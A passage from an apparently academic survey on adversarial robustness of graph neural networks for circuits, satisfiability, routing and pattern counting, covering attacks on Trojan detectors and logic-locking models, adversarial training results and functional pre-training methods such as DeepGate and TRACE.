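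To check whether the altered formulas were simply harder problems, Geisler and colleagues ran two conventional solvers, MiniSAT and Glucose, on 100 original and altered formulas. After deletions, MiniSAT's average time fell from 0.135 to 0.019 milliseconds. For satisfiable formulas, its time rose from 0.098 to 0.138 milliseconds, while Glucose took about as long as before. The times varied a lot between formulas, but they don't suggest that the problems had become much harder in general, so most of the difficulty was specific to NeuroSAT.

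It is less clear that NeuroSAT learned a shortcut. Its developers suspect that it answers "satisfiable" only when it finds a solution. If so, the attack may work by preventing its search from finishing, so the network would answer "unsatisfiable" by default. That would be a different failure from mistaking an adder for a comparator because of an XNOR gate. Geisler and colleagues propose that the training data covered an easier problem or contained spurious features, but also consider that the network may lack the expressive power for the task. Their experiments do not separate these possible causes. Further training on altered formulas raised accuracy under attack only from 50.0% to 54.0%.

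Also, no known efficient method solves every satisfiability problem, so no one should expect a network with a fixed number of layers to have learned one. It is more surprising that NeuroSAT fails on formulas so close to ones it gets right. *MILP-SAT-GNN* (2025) still describes the logical structure of formulas as hard for standard GNNs to capture fully.

### Adding cities to a route

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Geisler and colleagues found a way to add a city Z and still know the best route. Write ω(A, B) for the distance between two cities. Visiting Z between A and B instead of going directly adds a detour of

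D(A, B) = ω(A, Z) + ω(Z, B) − ω(A, B).

Suppose P and Q are neighbours on the old best route, and D(P, Q) is smaller than the detour for any other pair. Then inserting Z between P and Q gives the new best route. If a route visited Z between some other pair, R and S, removing Z would leave a round trip through the old cities, which cannot be shorter than the old best route. The route with Z would therefore be at least D(R, S) longer than the old best route, while inserting Z between P and Q adds only D(P, Q).

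One GNN predicts whether a round trip through a set of cities is possible within a given length. Geisler and colleagues tested it on problems with 20 to 40 cities, using lengths 2% above and 2% below the optimum. When a trip within the given length existed, adding five cities made the network's prediction wrong in most cases.

A second GNN, which predicts the route itself, did better. When five cities were added to 20-city problems, its routes were somewhat more than 2% longer than the best ones. On unaltered problems, a simple hand-written method that keeps inserting the farthest remaining city comes within 2.3% of the best routes. The network's routes were still reasonable, but they had lost much of their advantage over a simple rule.

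*Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that researchers have since trained solvers on progressively harder problems and combined several networks into one solver. Some have also found another way to avoid needing known answers: they change a problem only by lowering costs. The best solution cannot get worse after such a change, so if the solver's solution does, the solver has made an error.

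### Counting small patterns

A satisfiability solver may fail because the task is too hard for it. In *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023) trained networks to count triangles and four-node patterns in 30-node graphs, a task that a simple method can do quickly and exactly. The networks are supposed to detect these patterns, so recognising them is not a shortcut.

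Ordinary message-passing networks cannot count triangles in general, because they always produce the same output for some pairs of graphs with different numbers of triangles. Campi and colleagues therefore used two more powerful designs. According to theory, PPGN can count patterns with three nodes and I²-GNN can count patterns with four. Both were very accurate on unaltered graphs. I²-GNN's average error was 0.007 for triangles and 0.25 for four-node rings, compared with 2.6 and 6.3 for an ordinary GNN.

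The attack added or removed edges, up to 25% of the average number in a graph. An exact algorithm updated the true count after every change. An attack succeeded if the network's rounded answer went from right to wrong and its error more than doubled. In a stricter version, the attack had to keep the count the same. In the strictest version, it also had to keep exactly the same copies of the pattern and change only the surrounding edges.

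The scores below combine the success rates at all budgets. A score of 1 means the attack always succeeded, even when it could change only 1% of the edges. A "ring with a diagonal" has four nodes in a ring and one edge across it.

| Network | Pattern | Can count it in theory? | Any change | Same count | Same copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN | Triangle | Yes | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| PPGN | Four-node ring | No | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
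| PPGN | Ring with a diagonal | No | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| I²-GNN | Triangle | Yes | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| I²-GNN | Four-node ring | Yes | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| I²-GNN | Ring with a diagonal | Yes | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The I²-GNN results are more informative than PPGN's failures on four-node patterns, because PPGN has no theoretical guarantee of counting those patterns. I²-GNN is powerful enough to count four-node rings, but in the strictest test it still miscounted them when other edges were changed and every ring was left in place, so it must have been using something besides the rings.

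In a second experiment, with larger shifts, Campi and colleagues trained the networks on ten-node graphs with 30% of possible edges and tested them on graphs with 80%. I²-GNN's average error in counting triangles rose from 0.003 to 3.25, while a copy trained on the dense graphs had an error of 0.032. Retraining just the final layers on dense graphs reduced the error only to 0.20. The earlier layers were therefore part of the problem, because their vectors did not let the final layers recover the count accurately.

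Campi and colleagues conclude that the networks overfit their training distribution and do not learn to detect the patterns. This seems too strong for triangles. The error of 3.25 is only about 4% of the true count, because dense graphs contain many triangles, and no attack that kept the number of triangles the same succeeded against I²-GNN, so it had apparently learned to approximate the count well. Their conclusion fits the results for four-node rings much better, since the relative error there was 45%.

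The theory guarantees only that, for any two graphs with different counts, some setting of the network's weights tells them apart. It doesn't guarantee that a single setting works for all graphs, or that training will find such a setting.

A more expressive network would probably not stop circuit classifiers from failing by itself, although a lack of expressive power has been suggested as the cause. I²-GNN was more expressive than an ordinary GNN, and its task depended only on small neighbourhoods, but it still learned a rule that broke under small changes.

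### Programs as graphs

Computer programs are in principle a closer match to circuits. A program can be represented as a graph in which nodes are blocks of instructions and edges show which block can run next, and a GNN can use this graph to detect malware. A compiler, like a synthesis tool, can turn the same source code into many versions that behave identically but have different graphs. A malware detector trained on one compiler's output could therefore learn features of that compiler, much as a circuit classifier could learn features of a synthesis flow.

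This makes a similar failure plausible, but how much performance drops would depend on the detector and its training data. A fair test is harder to set up for programs than for circuits, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically. Experimenters therefore have to use changes already known to preserve behaviour, such as reordering two instructions that do not affect each other.

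### What is peculiar to circuits

In all of these fields, high accuracy on a standard test is a poor predictor of accuracy on slightly changed graphs. Carefully chosen changes do much more harm than random ones, both in Nettack's citation graphs and in NeuroSAT's formulas. The experiments on counting and satisfiability rule out a change in the correct answer as the explanation, so real errors of this kind also occur outside circuits.

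A circuit's structure can change to an unusual extent without changing its function. Someone can replace every gate in an adder and still have an adder, whereas an attacker who rewires all of a paper's citations has probably changed the evidence about its topic. The number of altered edges is therefore a poor measure of how much a circuit's function has changed. Defences for citation graphs are designed for attackers who change only a few edges, so they may offer little protection against a full resynthesis.

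Circuits also change without an attacker, through routine synthesis, whereas no ordinary process rewires citations while leaving the papers as they were.

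## Does training on rewritten circuits help?

An obvious remedy for a network that fails on rewritten circuits is to train it on them. Zhao and Shamsi used data augmentation, which adds random rewrites to the training set. Adversarial training searches for the rewrites that the current network handles worst and trains on those. Sreekumar and colleagues instead added newly written Trojans, which differ from rewrites because they have new functions.

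### Average case and worst case

Write θ for the network's parameters, f(C′; θ) for its prediction on a circuit C′, and ℓ for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the correct label y. Augmentation chooses θ to solve

min over θ of 𝔼[ the average of ℓ(f(C′; θ), y) over random rewrites C′ of C ]

where 𝔼 is the expected value over labelled circuits (C, y). Adversarial training replaces the inner average with a maximum:

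min over θ of 𝔼[ the maximum of ℓ(f(C′; θ), y) over all C′ in E_B(C) ]

E_B(C) is the set of circuits that are equivalent to C and stay within a budget B, which might limit the number of replaced gates or the increase in area.

Suppose a circuit has 100 possible rewrites. One choice of θ gives a loss of 0.1 on 99 of them and 5 on the last, while another gives a loss of 0.3 on all 100. Augmentation leads to the first choice because its average loss is lower, at about 0.15, whereas adversarial training leads to the second because its worst loss is 0.3 instead of 5. An attacker who can try a few hundred rewrites will probably find the one with a loss of 5, so the second choice is safer.

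Both formulas assume that y is still correct after the rewrite. If the task is to label gates, the training program also has to give every new gate a label.

### The inner search

Finding the maximum loss takes the most computation. For images, a program can compute how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel and adjust all the pixels to increase it. A similar method works for citation graphs. The program treats each possible edge as a number between 0 and 1, adjusts these numbers to increase the loss, then converts them into a set of whole edges within the limit on edge changes.

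A circuit has no such intermediate states. An inverter that is 40% present doesn't compute anything, so the program has to try complete rewrites:

1. Take a training circuit and apply one permitted rewrite.
2. Confirm that the result is equivalent, or use only rewrites already known to be.
3. Convert the new circuit into a graph, with new features and labels.
4. Run the current network on it and record the loss.
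5. Repeat for other rewrites, keep the one with the highest loss, and continue from there until the budget runs out.
6. Update the network on the circuits found.

Updating the model changes which rewrites are most damaging, so the search has to start again. The number of candidates also grows quickly, since a circuit with 1,000 places to rewrite has 499,500 possible pairs of places. Gohil and colleagues note that synthesising a large circuit can take several minutes. At three minutes per synthesis, trying 100 candidates for each of 100 circuits would take one machine about three weeks per round of training.

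In practice, the search therefore finds a fairly bad rewrite, not the worst one. If the search is too weak, the network learns to resist it but may still fail against a better one.

### R-HTDetector

*R-HTDetector* (2022) describes itself as the first use of adversarial training in Trojan detection. Its authors include Nozawa and Hasegawa, who had worked on the earlier attack with small gate replacements. The detector is the same kind of network as in that attack, with 51 hand-designed features for each wire, rather than a GNN. The paper suggests that the method would also work for detectors that learn from graphs, but does not test this.

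The search can change only the Trojan, using 16 replacement patterns. Twelve replace a logic gate with several gates, one replaces a multiplexer (which passes on one of its inputs, chosen by a control signal) and one inserts two inverters on a wire. The other two replace a flip-flop, which stores one bit. One of these two may not be exactly equivalent, because the paper allows it on the grounds that a Trojan has no strict operating conditions. The paper mentions De Morgan rewrites as another possibility but does not include them.

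Training begins with one or five ordinary passes through the data, depending on the set of benchmarks. The program then takes 16 wires at a time and selects 10% of the Trojan wires among them. For each selected wire, it rewrites the Trojan so that the current network is less likely to flag that wire. The network then trains on the original and rewritten examples together. The program creates no rewritten examples for clean wires, because someone hiding a Trojan has little reason to make clean wires look suspicious.

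The researchers used two sets of benchmarks. Trust-HUB has 14 netlists with 410 Trojan wires, and TRIT-TC has 15 netlists with 86 Trojan wires. They trained separate detectors for each set and tested each circuit with a detector that had not been trained on it. The attacks replaced up to five gates in Trust-HUB circuits and four in TRIT-TC circuits. One attack was designed to hide the most suspicious wire, and the other two were designed to hide the Trojan's wires as a group. The table shows averages over circuits, with ranges for the three attacks.

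| | Trust-HUB, ordinary training | Trust-HUB, adversarial training | TRIT-TC, ordinary training | TRIT-TC, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan wires found in original circuits | 75.2% | 83.5% | 79.2% | 94.9% |
| Trojan wires found in rewritten circuits | 42.2% to 50.2% | 78.3% to 85.6% | 32.3% to 32.8% | 74.4% to 79.8% |
| Clean wires correctly passed in original circuits | 96.8% | 94.6% | 95.9% | 85.3% |

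Adversarial training recovered most of the detections lost to rewriting but raised more false alarms. Clean wires vastly outnumber Trojan wires, so small differences in the last row can mean many more false alarms. In the original TRIT-TC circuits, the percentages for individual netlists imply that the number of Trojan wires found rose from 66 to 81 out of 86, while false alarms rose from about 950 to about 3,400.

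A detector that flags more wires of every kind will also find more rewritten Trojan wires. The researchers could have checked for this by lowering the ordinary detector's threshold until it raised as many false alarms as the hardened one, then comparing how many Trojan wires each found. On Trust-HUB, the false alarm rate rose only from 3.2% to 5.4%, so indiscriminate flagging is a less likely explanation there. The two detectors also trained for different numbers of passes and with different batch sizes, which could account for some of the difference.

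It is unclear whether the attacks targeted the hardened detector. According to one passage in the paper, the attacker generates rewrites against the ordinary model, but according to another, each detector faced rewrites generated against itself. The percentages fit the first description better. For the benchmark s35932-T100, they imply that the three attacks produced Trojans with the same numbers of wires (26, 24 and 25) for both detectors. This match would be unlikely if the researchers had attacked the detectors separately. The hardened detector may therefore have faced only rewrites chosen to mislead the ordinary model.

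The paper also offers a proof that its training defeats any attack of this kind. For each Trojan wire, it considers the original feature vector and the most damaging rewritten one. It argues that every weaker attack gives a vector whose entries all lie between those of these two, and that a well-trained continuous classifier that classifies both correctly will also classify everything between them correctly. This last step is an assumption, because a continuous function can be high at 0 and at 1 and still dip in the middle. The measured detection rates of 74% to 86% also show that the proof's conditions did not fully hold in practice.

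### ALMOST

In ALMOST, Chowdhury and colleagues applied adversarial training to a GNN for the opposite purpose, to protect locked circuits against the OMLA attack. They used it to make a model of the attacker more robust, then looked for circuits that would defeat that model.

The owner of a locked circuit can choose the synthesis recipe, the sequence of steps by which the tool restructures the circuit. The best recipe would reduce the attacker's accuracy to 50%. Lower accuracy would not be better, because an attacker who knew that 90% of the predicted key bits were wrong could invert them all.

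To get labelled training examples, an attacker using OMLA adds new key-controlled gates to the locked circuit, chooses their key bits, and synthesises the circuit again with the owner's recipe. The owner would have to train a new attacker model on each recipe to judge it properly, which would be too slow for a search through many recipes. A model trained on one recipe is also unreliable for judging another. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a model on each of two recipes for the benchmark c5315. The first model's accuracy fell from 57.52% on its own recipe to 53.78% on the other, and the second's fell from 58.91% to 52.27%. Since guessing gives 50%, the first model lost about half of its advantage over chance, and the second lost about three-quarters.

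This is direct evidence of what happens when only the synthesis settings change and the source design, tool and gate library stay the same.

Chowdhury and colleagues therefore trained a single model to work across recipes:

min over θ of max over S of (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(M(xᵢ(S); θ), yᵢ)

Here S is a recipe, M is the attacker's network, and xᵢ(S) is the neighbourhood of the i-th key-controlled gate after synthesis with S. The maximum is over a single recipe applied to all m examples, whereas the general objective chooses a separate rewrite for each circuit. Training started with 1,000 examples from random recipes. After every 50 passes through the data, a search looked for a recipe that misled the current model, and examples from that recipe were added to the training set. Synthesis provides no gradients, so the search used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting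 stuck.

They compared this model with one trained on a single standard recipe and one trained only on random recipes. The averages below are calculated from their results for seven benchmark circuits with keys of 64 and 128 bits.

| Training recipes | Accuracy on the standard recipe | Average accuracy on 1,000 random recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe only | 60.7% | 54.5% |
| Random recipes | 59.5% | 57.6% |
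| Random and adversarial recipes | 60.8% | 61.2% |

Training on random recipes recovered about half of the accuracy lost on unfamiliar recipes. Adding adversarial recipes to the training set recovered all of it without reducing accuracy on the standard recipe. Training on both also gave higher accuracy on random recipes than training on random recipes alone, although the extra training examples may explain some of this gain.

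The results suggest that the original OMLA model lost accuracy on new recipes largely because it had been trained on only one. The same kind of GNN could do better, so limited expressive power was not the main problem. But the recovery was fairly modest, since even the best model got only about six key bits in ten right. The models were also trained on relocked versions of the circuit they later attacked, so the attacks did not test them on a new design or tool.

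The owner can then search for a recipe that defeats the hardened model. OMLA's average accuracy fell from about 61% on circuits made with the standard recipe to about 51% on circuits made with the chosen recipes, and area changed by at most about 3%. Chowdhury and colleagues claim that this protection holds even if the attacker knows the recipe. If so, the recipes may have destroyed the evidence about the key instead of exposing a flaw in the hardened model, in which case further training could not have helped.

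An attacker might try to restore the evidence by resynthesising the circuit. Chowdhury and colleagues tested recipes that reduced area or delay and found no clear connection with the attack's accuracy, so they argue that an attacker would not know which recipe to use. An attacker could use many recipes instead, and *Resynthesis-based Attacks Against Logic Locking* proposes systematically resynthesising a locked circuit with different settings to obtain many equivalent versions before attacking. *Logic Locking at the Frontiers of Machine Learning* (2021) had already warned against relying on synthesis for security, because its rules are predictable and reversible. *Revisiting Logic Encryption* (2025) included a resynthesis attack in its tests, alongside OMLA and GNN-RE.

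### How strong should the training attack be?

Training on stronger attacks does not always improve a network. When Geisler and colleagues trained NeuroSAT further on altered formulas, severe changes harmed its performance, so they reduced the attack's budget for satisfiable formulas from 5% of the literals to 1% and altered only 5% of the training formulas.

Adversarial training made NeuroSAT slightly more robust. On formulas with 50 to 100 variables, accuracy under attack rose from 39.4% to 44.4%. A network trained on 10% more ordinary formulas scored 37.9%, so the gain did not come merely from extra data. Accuracy also improved on most sets of unaltered formulas, though it fell from 66.1% to 63.7% on one external benchmark, a difference within the margin of error. NeuroSAT still failed on most of the attacked formulas, so knowing the correct labels exactly was not enough to make adversarial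 training work well.

### Defences that fail when the attack adapts

A network trained to withstand one family of rewrites may still fail against another. R-HTDetector used the same 16 patterns in training and testing, and ALMOST built all its recipes from the same seven kinds of transformation. A network could learn to ignore inserted inverter pairs, for example, and still fail when a tool rebuilds an adder around a different carry circuit.

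An attacker who knows how a defence works can also look for changes it does not cover. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 49 defences for general graphs and found that almost none had been tested against an attack designed for them. Researchers usually generated graphs to mislead an ordinary GCN and then tested the defended network on them.

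Mujkanovic and colleagues chose seven popular defences and designed an attack for each. Jaccard-GCN deletes citations between papers whose features have little in common, since earlier attacks tended to add such citations. The adapted attack considered only citations that the filter would keep, and a first working version took about half an hour to develop. SVD-GCN simplifies the whole graph mathematically to remove unusual edges. The attack on it took three days to develop and reduced its accuracy on one citation graph to 24% or lower.

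The adapted attacks reduced robustness by 40% on average, on a measure that combines results over a range of attack budgets. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN when the attack targeted the whole test set. Mujkanovic and colleagues chose the defences before running any experiments, so they did not simply pick weak ones.

However, they left out adversarial training. An adapted attack on it would have taken a great deal of computation in some of their settings, and they considered its value for graphs an open question. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence against hardened circuit classifiers. It is unclear which network the attacks on R-HTDetector targeted, and these results do show why that matters.

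### Better adversarial training for graphs

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that adversarial training can work well on graphs but that earlier studies tested it badly. The test nodes in those studies were already in the training graph, though without their labels, so a network could appear perfectly robust by memorising the original graph and ignoring every later change.

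Earlier studies also used self-training, in which one network predicts labels for the unlabelled papers and a second network trains on these predictions. Gosch and colleagues found that most of the reported robustness came from self-training, because it gave the second network information about the unaltered test papers. Adversarial training without self-training could make a GCN less robust.

They therefore removed the test papers from the training graph. They also used a more flexible GNN called GPRGNN, which computes

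softmax( Σₖ γₖ Lᵏ H )

H contains vectors computed from each paper's own words, and Lᵏ spreads this information k steps through the graph. Softmax turns the result into class probabilities. The weights γₖ are learned, so training can change how much the network relies on information from each distance, unlike in an ordinary GCN.

The third change limited how many edges the attack could alter at each node, normally to half the number of the node's neighbours. With only an overall limit, an attack could replace a paper's entire neighbourhood and perhaps change its true topic. In an illustration on a small social network, a GPRGNN trained without the per-node limit almost stopped using the edges.

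The table shows accuracy on Citeseer, a citation graph. Each attack targeted the network being tested, and the number of edges it could change was at most 25% of the number the test papers had. Local limits apply to each node.

| Network | Attack used in training | No attack | Attack with local limits | Attack without local limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | None | 72.0% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| GCN | With local limits | 71.8% | 56.2% | 46.1% |
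| GPRGNN | None | 74.2% | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| GPRGNN | With local limits | 73.7% | 70.1% | 60.9% |
| GPRGNN | Without local limits | 72.6% | 68.5% | 64.3% |

Adversarial training helped both networks, but it helped GPRGNN much more. This suggests that making a circuit classifier more robust may require a network that can adjust how it combines information, as well as better training examples.

The results are some evidence that hardening also works against unfamiliar attacks. Each version of GPRGNN did slightly better against the attack it had trained on, by 1.6 and 3.4 points, but both differences are within the margin of error. However, the two attacks use similar methods, and both add or remove edges. Switching from single-gate replacements to a new synthesis tool would be a much larger change than switching between these two attacks.

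### What a circuit defence should have to pass

A convincing test would use rewrites from tools and rules that were not used in training. For example, researchers could train a network on circuits rewritten by an open-source tool and test it on circuits rewritten by a commercial tool with a different gate library. The test designs should also be new. AttackGNN used circuits from the training sets of GNN4IP and GNN-RE, and a defence tested this way could succeed by memorising them.

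The test also needs an adaptive search that runs against the hardened network itself and is stronger than the search used in training. Researchers could start from NetDeTox, which needs only the network's score and the circuit's area, but they would first have to adapt it to the defence.

Finally, accuracy on ordinary circuits should not fall, and Trojan detectors should not raise more false alarms. Geisler and colleagues argue that robustness need not reduce accuracy when every permitted change has a known correct answer, because a network that always gave the correct answer would be both accurate and robust. This applies to circuits only if the network's input is enough to determine the answer. If a rewritten Trojan wire has the same 51 features as a clean wire elsewhere, training cannot make a detector label both correctly.

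The TRIT-TC results may partly reflect this problem, since the R-HTDetector paper notes that the small Trojans in that set tend to have features similar to those of clean wires. The paper suggests combining structural features with measures of signal behaviour, such as how often a wire switches between 0 and 1, which equivalent rewrites should leave unchanged.

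## Can a network be trained to represent what a circuit computes?

Adversarial training gives a classifier the correct label for each rewritten circuit it trains on. Another approach is to train a network, before it learns any particular task, to produce vectors that reflect what a circuit computes. If a circuit and all its rewrites had the same vector, a classifier that read only the vector would give them the same label, even for kinds of rewrite absent from training.

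Researchers have used two training signals to try to teach networks what a circuit computes. Contrastive learning pulls together the vectors of a circuit and its rewrite and pushes apart those of unmatched circuits. Functional supervision trains the network to predict simulation results, such as how often each wire carries a 1.

### Matching circuits with their rewrites

Let h be the vector of a circuit, h⁺ the vector of an equivalent version of it, and h₁, …, hₖ the vectors of other circuits in the same training batch. The usual contrastive loss, called InfoNCE, is

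ℓ = −ln [ exp(s(h, h⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s(h, hᵢ)/τ) ) ]

where s is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The temperature τ is a positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, when h is much closer to h⁺ than to any of the other vectors.

The adder circuit (a XOR b) AND c, its XNOR rewrite and the comparator circuit (a XNOR b) AND c from the earlier example show how this works. An untrained network that responds mainly to gate types might give the rewrite a similarity of 0.2 to the original and 0.8 to the comparator circuit. With τ = 0.5, the loss for the rewrite is

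−ln [ e^0.4 / (e^0.4 + e^1.6) ] = −ln [ 1.49 / (1.49 + 4.95) ] ≈ 1.46.

If training changes the similarities to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss becomes

−ln [ e^1.8 / (e^1.8 + e^0.2) ] = −ln [ 6.05 / (6.05 + 1.22) ] ≈ 0.18.

The comparator circuit is a difficult unmatched example because it looks so much like the rewrite. Most circuits in a random batch differ from each other in many ways, while a rewrite that replaces a few gates leaves the rest of the circuit unchanged. The network can then match the pair by the unchanged part without learning anything about function, which is the same shortcut problem the training is meant to solve. *DeepGate2* (Shi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection to contrastive training with rewrites that are too weak or too uniform. *Thor* makes the task harder by adding unmatched examples, made by slightly changing a circuit's function and wiring.

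Contrastive training can also introduce errors. If a batch contains two equivalent circuits that nobody has marked as a pair, the loss pushes their representations apart.

### FGNN on unfamiliar adders

In *Functionality Matters in Netlist Representation Learning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) say that, to their knowledge, they were the first to pre-train a network this way on gate-level circuits. Their network, FGNN, has a separate update rule for each of eight gate types. It works from a circuit's inputs to its outputs, computing each gate's vector after the vectors of the gates that feed it. To produce a matched pair, they made two versions of a netlist, each by replacing randomly chosen pieces with equivalent ones. Training began with four-input circuits and one replacement, and moved on to eight inputs and four replacements.

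FGNN was then trained to find the output wires of adders inside a processor. The training data came from one processor and the test data from another, each in versions with six different adder designs. The test always included all six designs, while the training data included between one and six. GraphSAGE and ABGNN, an earlier GNN for finding arithmetic blocks, learned mainly from structure. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of output wires found with the share of reported wires that were correct.

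| Adder designs in training | GraphSAGE | ABGNN | FGNN without contrastive training | FGNN with contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6% | 68.2% | 71.5% | 75.3% |
| 2 | 75.7% | 74.0% | 78.8% | 83.9% |
| 3 | 86.5% | 88.1% | 91.4% | 93.7% |
| 6 | 91.7% | 94.1% | 95.2% | 95.7% |

Contrastive training helped most when the test contained many unfamiliar designs. It added four to five points when the network trained on one or two designs, but only half a point when it trained on all six. One would expect this if contrastive training taught the network something about function that carries over between designs.

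Most of the weakness remained, however. When trained on one design instead of six, GraphSAGE lost 26 points and the contrastively trained FGNN lost 20. Some of this loss may come from having less training data rather than fewer designs, but a network that had learned to represent addition should not have needed training on each kind of adder.

In a second test, FGNN classified whole netlists as adders, subtractors, multipliers or dividers. Most of the test circuits had designs that were absent from training, but the divider designs had all appeared in it. FGNN was correct on 97.5% of the circuits, compared with 91.3% for the next best network and 76.2% for GIN, a general-purpose GNN. The other networks had no pre-training, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from contrastive learning and how much from FGNN's architecture. Neither test isolated the effect of changing the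 synthesis tool or gate library, or included a search for rewrites that make FGNN fail.

Equivalent circuits can still have different vectors after successful training. *ATLAS* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses InfoNCE on equivalent circuits to pre-train a model that predicts power consumption. Because power depends on the actual gates, it also trains the network to predict each circuit's gate count. The resulting vectors describe both function and structure, so a classifier trained on them could still rely on the structural part.

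### Learning from simulation

Li, Khan and colleagues (*DeepGate*, 2021) trained a GNN to predict the signal probability of every gate, a quantity that Zhao and Shamsi later used as an input feature. They first converted each circuit into an and-inverter graph, which contains only two-input AND gates and inverters. They obtained the correct probabilities by simulating the circuit on up to 100,000 random inputs. The network received only gate types and wiring.

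DeepGate's design imitates some aspects of logic. An AND gate outputs 0 whenever either input is 0, so the network can learn to give some inputs more weight than others. The network passes information forwards and backwards through the circuit ten times. It also has extra edges where two paths from the same gate rejoin, because signals on such paths are not independent.

DeepGate's average error was 0.020 on held-out pieces of benchmark circuits, compared with 0.139 for the best GCN. On five much larger circuits, DeepGate's average error was between 0.007 and 0.039. A network could not make such accurate predictions from local wiring alone, so DeepGate must have learned to follow probabilities through a circuit fairly well.

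Because gates with different functions can have the same signal probability, DeepGate2 adds a measure that compares truth tables. If Tᵢ and Tⱼ are the outputs of gates i and j for the same list of inputs, their distance is the share of entries that differ:

D(i, j) = (number of inputs for which Tᵢ and Tⱼ differ) / (number of inputs in the list)

The table applies this measure to four functions of two inputs.

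| Function | Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Signal probability | Distance from a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a XOR b | 0, 1, 1, 0 | ½ | 0 |
| a XNOR b | 1, 0, 0, 1 | ½ | 1 |
| a | 0, 0, 1, 1 | ½ | ½ |
| a OR b | 0, 1, 1, 1 | ¾ | ¼ |

DeepGate2 trains the distance between two gates' vectors, 1 − s(hᵢ, hⱼ), to match D(i, j) after putting both on the same scale. This loss also trains the network to represent how different two functions are, whereas InfoNCE treats every unmatched circuit as simply different.

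Full truth tables are too long for large circuits, so Shi and colleagues simulated a limited number of inputs. They compared only pairs of gates with the same external inputs, similar signal probabilities and similar depth in the circuit, and kept those whose truth tables differed in less than 20% or more than 80% of entries. DeepGate2 keeps two vectors for each gate, one for structure and one for function. But the functional vector is computed partly from structural vectors, so rewriting the circuit can change it too.

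*DeepGate3* (2024) and *DeepGate4* (2025) extend supervision from single gates to small pieces of a circuit. The networks predict the complete truth table of each piece and the distance between the truth tables of two pieces. They also learn structural quantities, such as the number of edits needed to turn one piece into another.

This supervision encourages a network to learn what a circuit computes, but it does not directly train the network to represent a netlist and its rewrite alike. The network should predict the same signal probability for two equivalent gates, yet the vectors it predicts from can still differ in ways that do not affect the prediction.

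### Does ordinary message passing suit computation?

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, argue that the usual ways of combining neighbours' vectors, by sum, mean or maximum, suit circuits poorly because the result doesn't depend on the order of the vectors. This is harmless for an AND gate, since a AND b equals b AND a. But swapping a multiplexer's control signal with one of its other inputs changes the function, while the sum of the three vectors stays the same. They also object that ordinary message passing processes each input separately before combining the results, although a gate's output depends on its inputs jointly.

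TRACE instead treats each gate as a short sequence made up of the gate type followed by the inputs in order. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, turns this sequence into the gate's vector. TRACE works through the circuit level by level, so each gate's inputs already have vectors when it reaches the gate.

The other new element is the training target, which Zheng and colleagues call function shift. TRACE uses a formula to estimate the probability that a gate outputs 1, treating the gate's inputs as independent, and trains the network to predict only the difference between that estimate and the correct value. For example, suppose x, y and z are independent and each is 1 with probability p. Let a = x AND y, b = y AND z, and c = a AND b. Both a and b are 1 with probability p², so the estimate for c is p⁴. But a and b share the input y, and c is 1 exactly when x, y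 and z are all 1, which has probability p³. For p = ½, the estimate is 1/16 and the correct value is 1/8, so the network should predict 1/16.

In one test, a network had to find the equivalent version of a circuit among 1,024 candidates by comparing vectors. On and-inverter graphs, TRACE ranked the right circuit first 92.7% of the time, compared with 88.7% for FGNN2 (a successor to FGNN), 88.6% for GraphSAGE and 83.0% for a GCN. On netlists made from a library of standard gates, TRACE scored 90.8%, GraphSAGE 86.1% and the GCN 58.0%.

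The high scores of ordinary GNNs suggest the test is not a very strict measure of function. The wrong candidates were other circuits, which probably differed from the query in size and layout as well as function. A better test would add near-copies of the query, each with one gate changed so that it computes something else, and check whether the network ranks the true equivalent above them.

The other results support the argument about aggregation only in part:

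| Network | Error in signal probability, and-inverter graphs | With function shift | Error in signal probability, standard-gate netlists | With function shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 0.143 | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| TRACE | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.013 |

On and-inverter graphs, the new training target removed most of GraphSAGE's error, even though GraphSAGE still combined inputs in the same way. Input order cannot explain TRACE's remaining advantage there either, because the order of an AND gate's inputs doesn't affect its output and an inverter has only one input. On netlists with more complex gates, the new target barely helped GraphSAGE but cut TRACE's error by almost two-thirds. This result fits the argument better, since input order matters for some of those gates.

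A network can predict signal probability almost perfectly and still be rather poor at predicting how similar two gates' truth tables are. TRACE's predictions accounted for 98.9% of the variation in signal probability on and-inverter graphs but only 63.3% of the variation in similarity. For DeepGate2, the figures were 98.3% and 50.2%.

### Do the vectors stay the same after synthesis?

None of these experiments directly measured how much a network's vectors change when a circuit is resynthesised. *CircuitGate* includes such a test and presents a network designed to do well on it. Besides exchanging messages between neighbours, the network gives every gate a summary of all the external inputs that can reach it, however far away. It also records whether a signal passes through an odd or even number of inversions on the way. Training penalises predictions that break simple laws of probability,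 such as the rule that the signal probabilities before and after an inverter must add up to 1.

The summary of inputs is more stable than a count of neighbouring gates, but a rewrite can still change it. For example, the function a can be rewritten as (a AND b) OR (a AND (NOT b)), so that the input b reaches the output gate even though it does not affect the result.

For the stability test, the researchers applied four synthesis transformations to each of 20 circuits and confirmed that the whole circuits remained equivalent. They then matched gates that compute the same function before and after each transformation. If X holds the matched gates' vectors before the change, one per row, and Y holds those after it, centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

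CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

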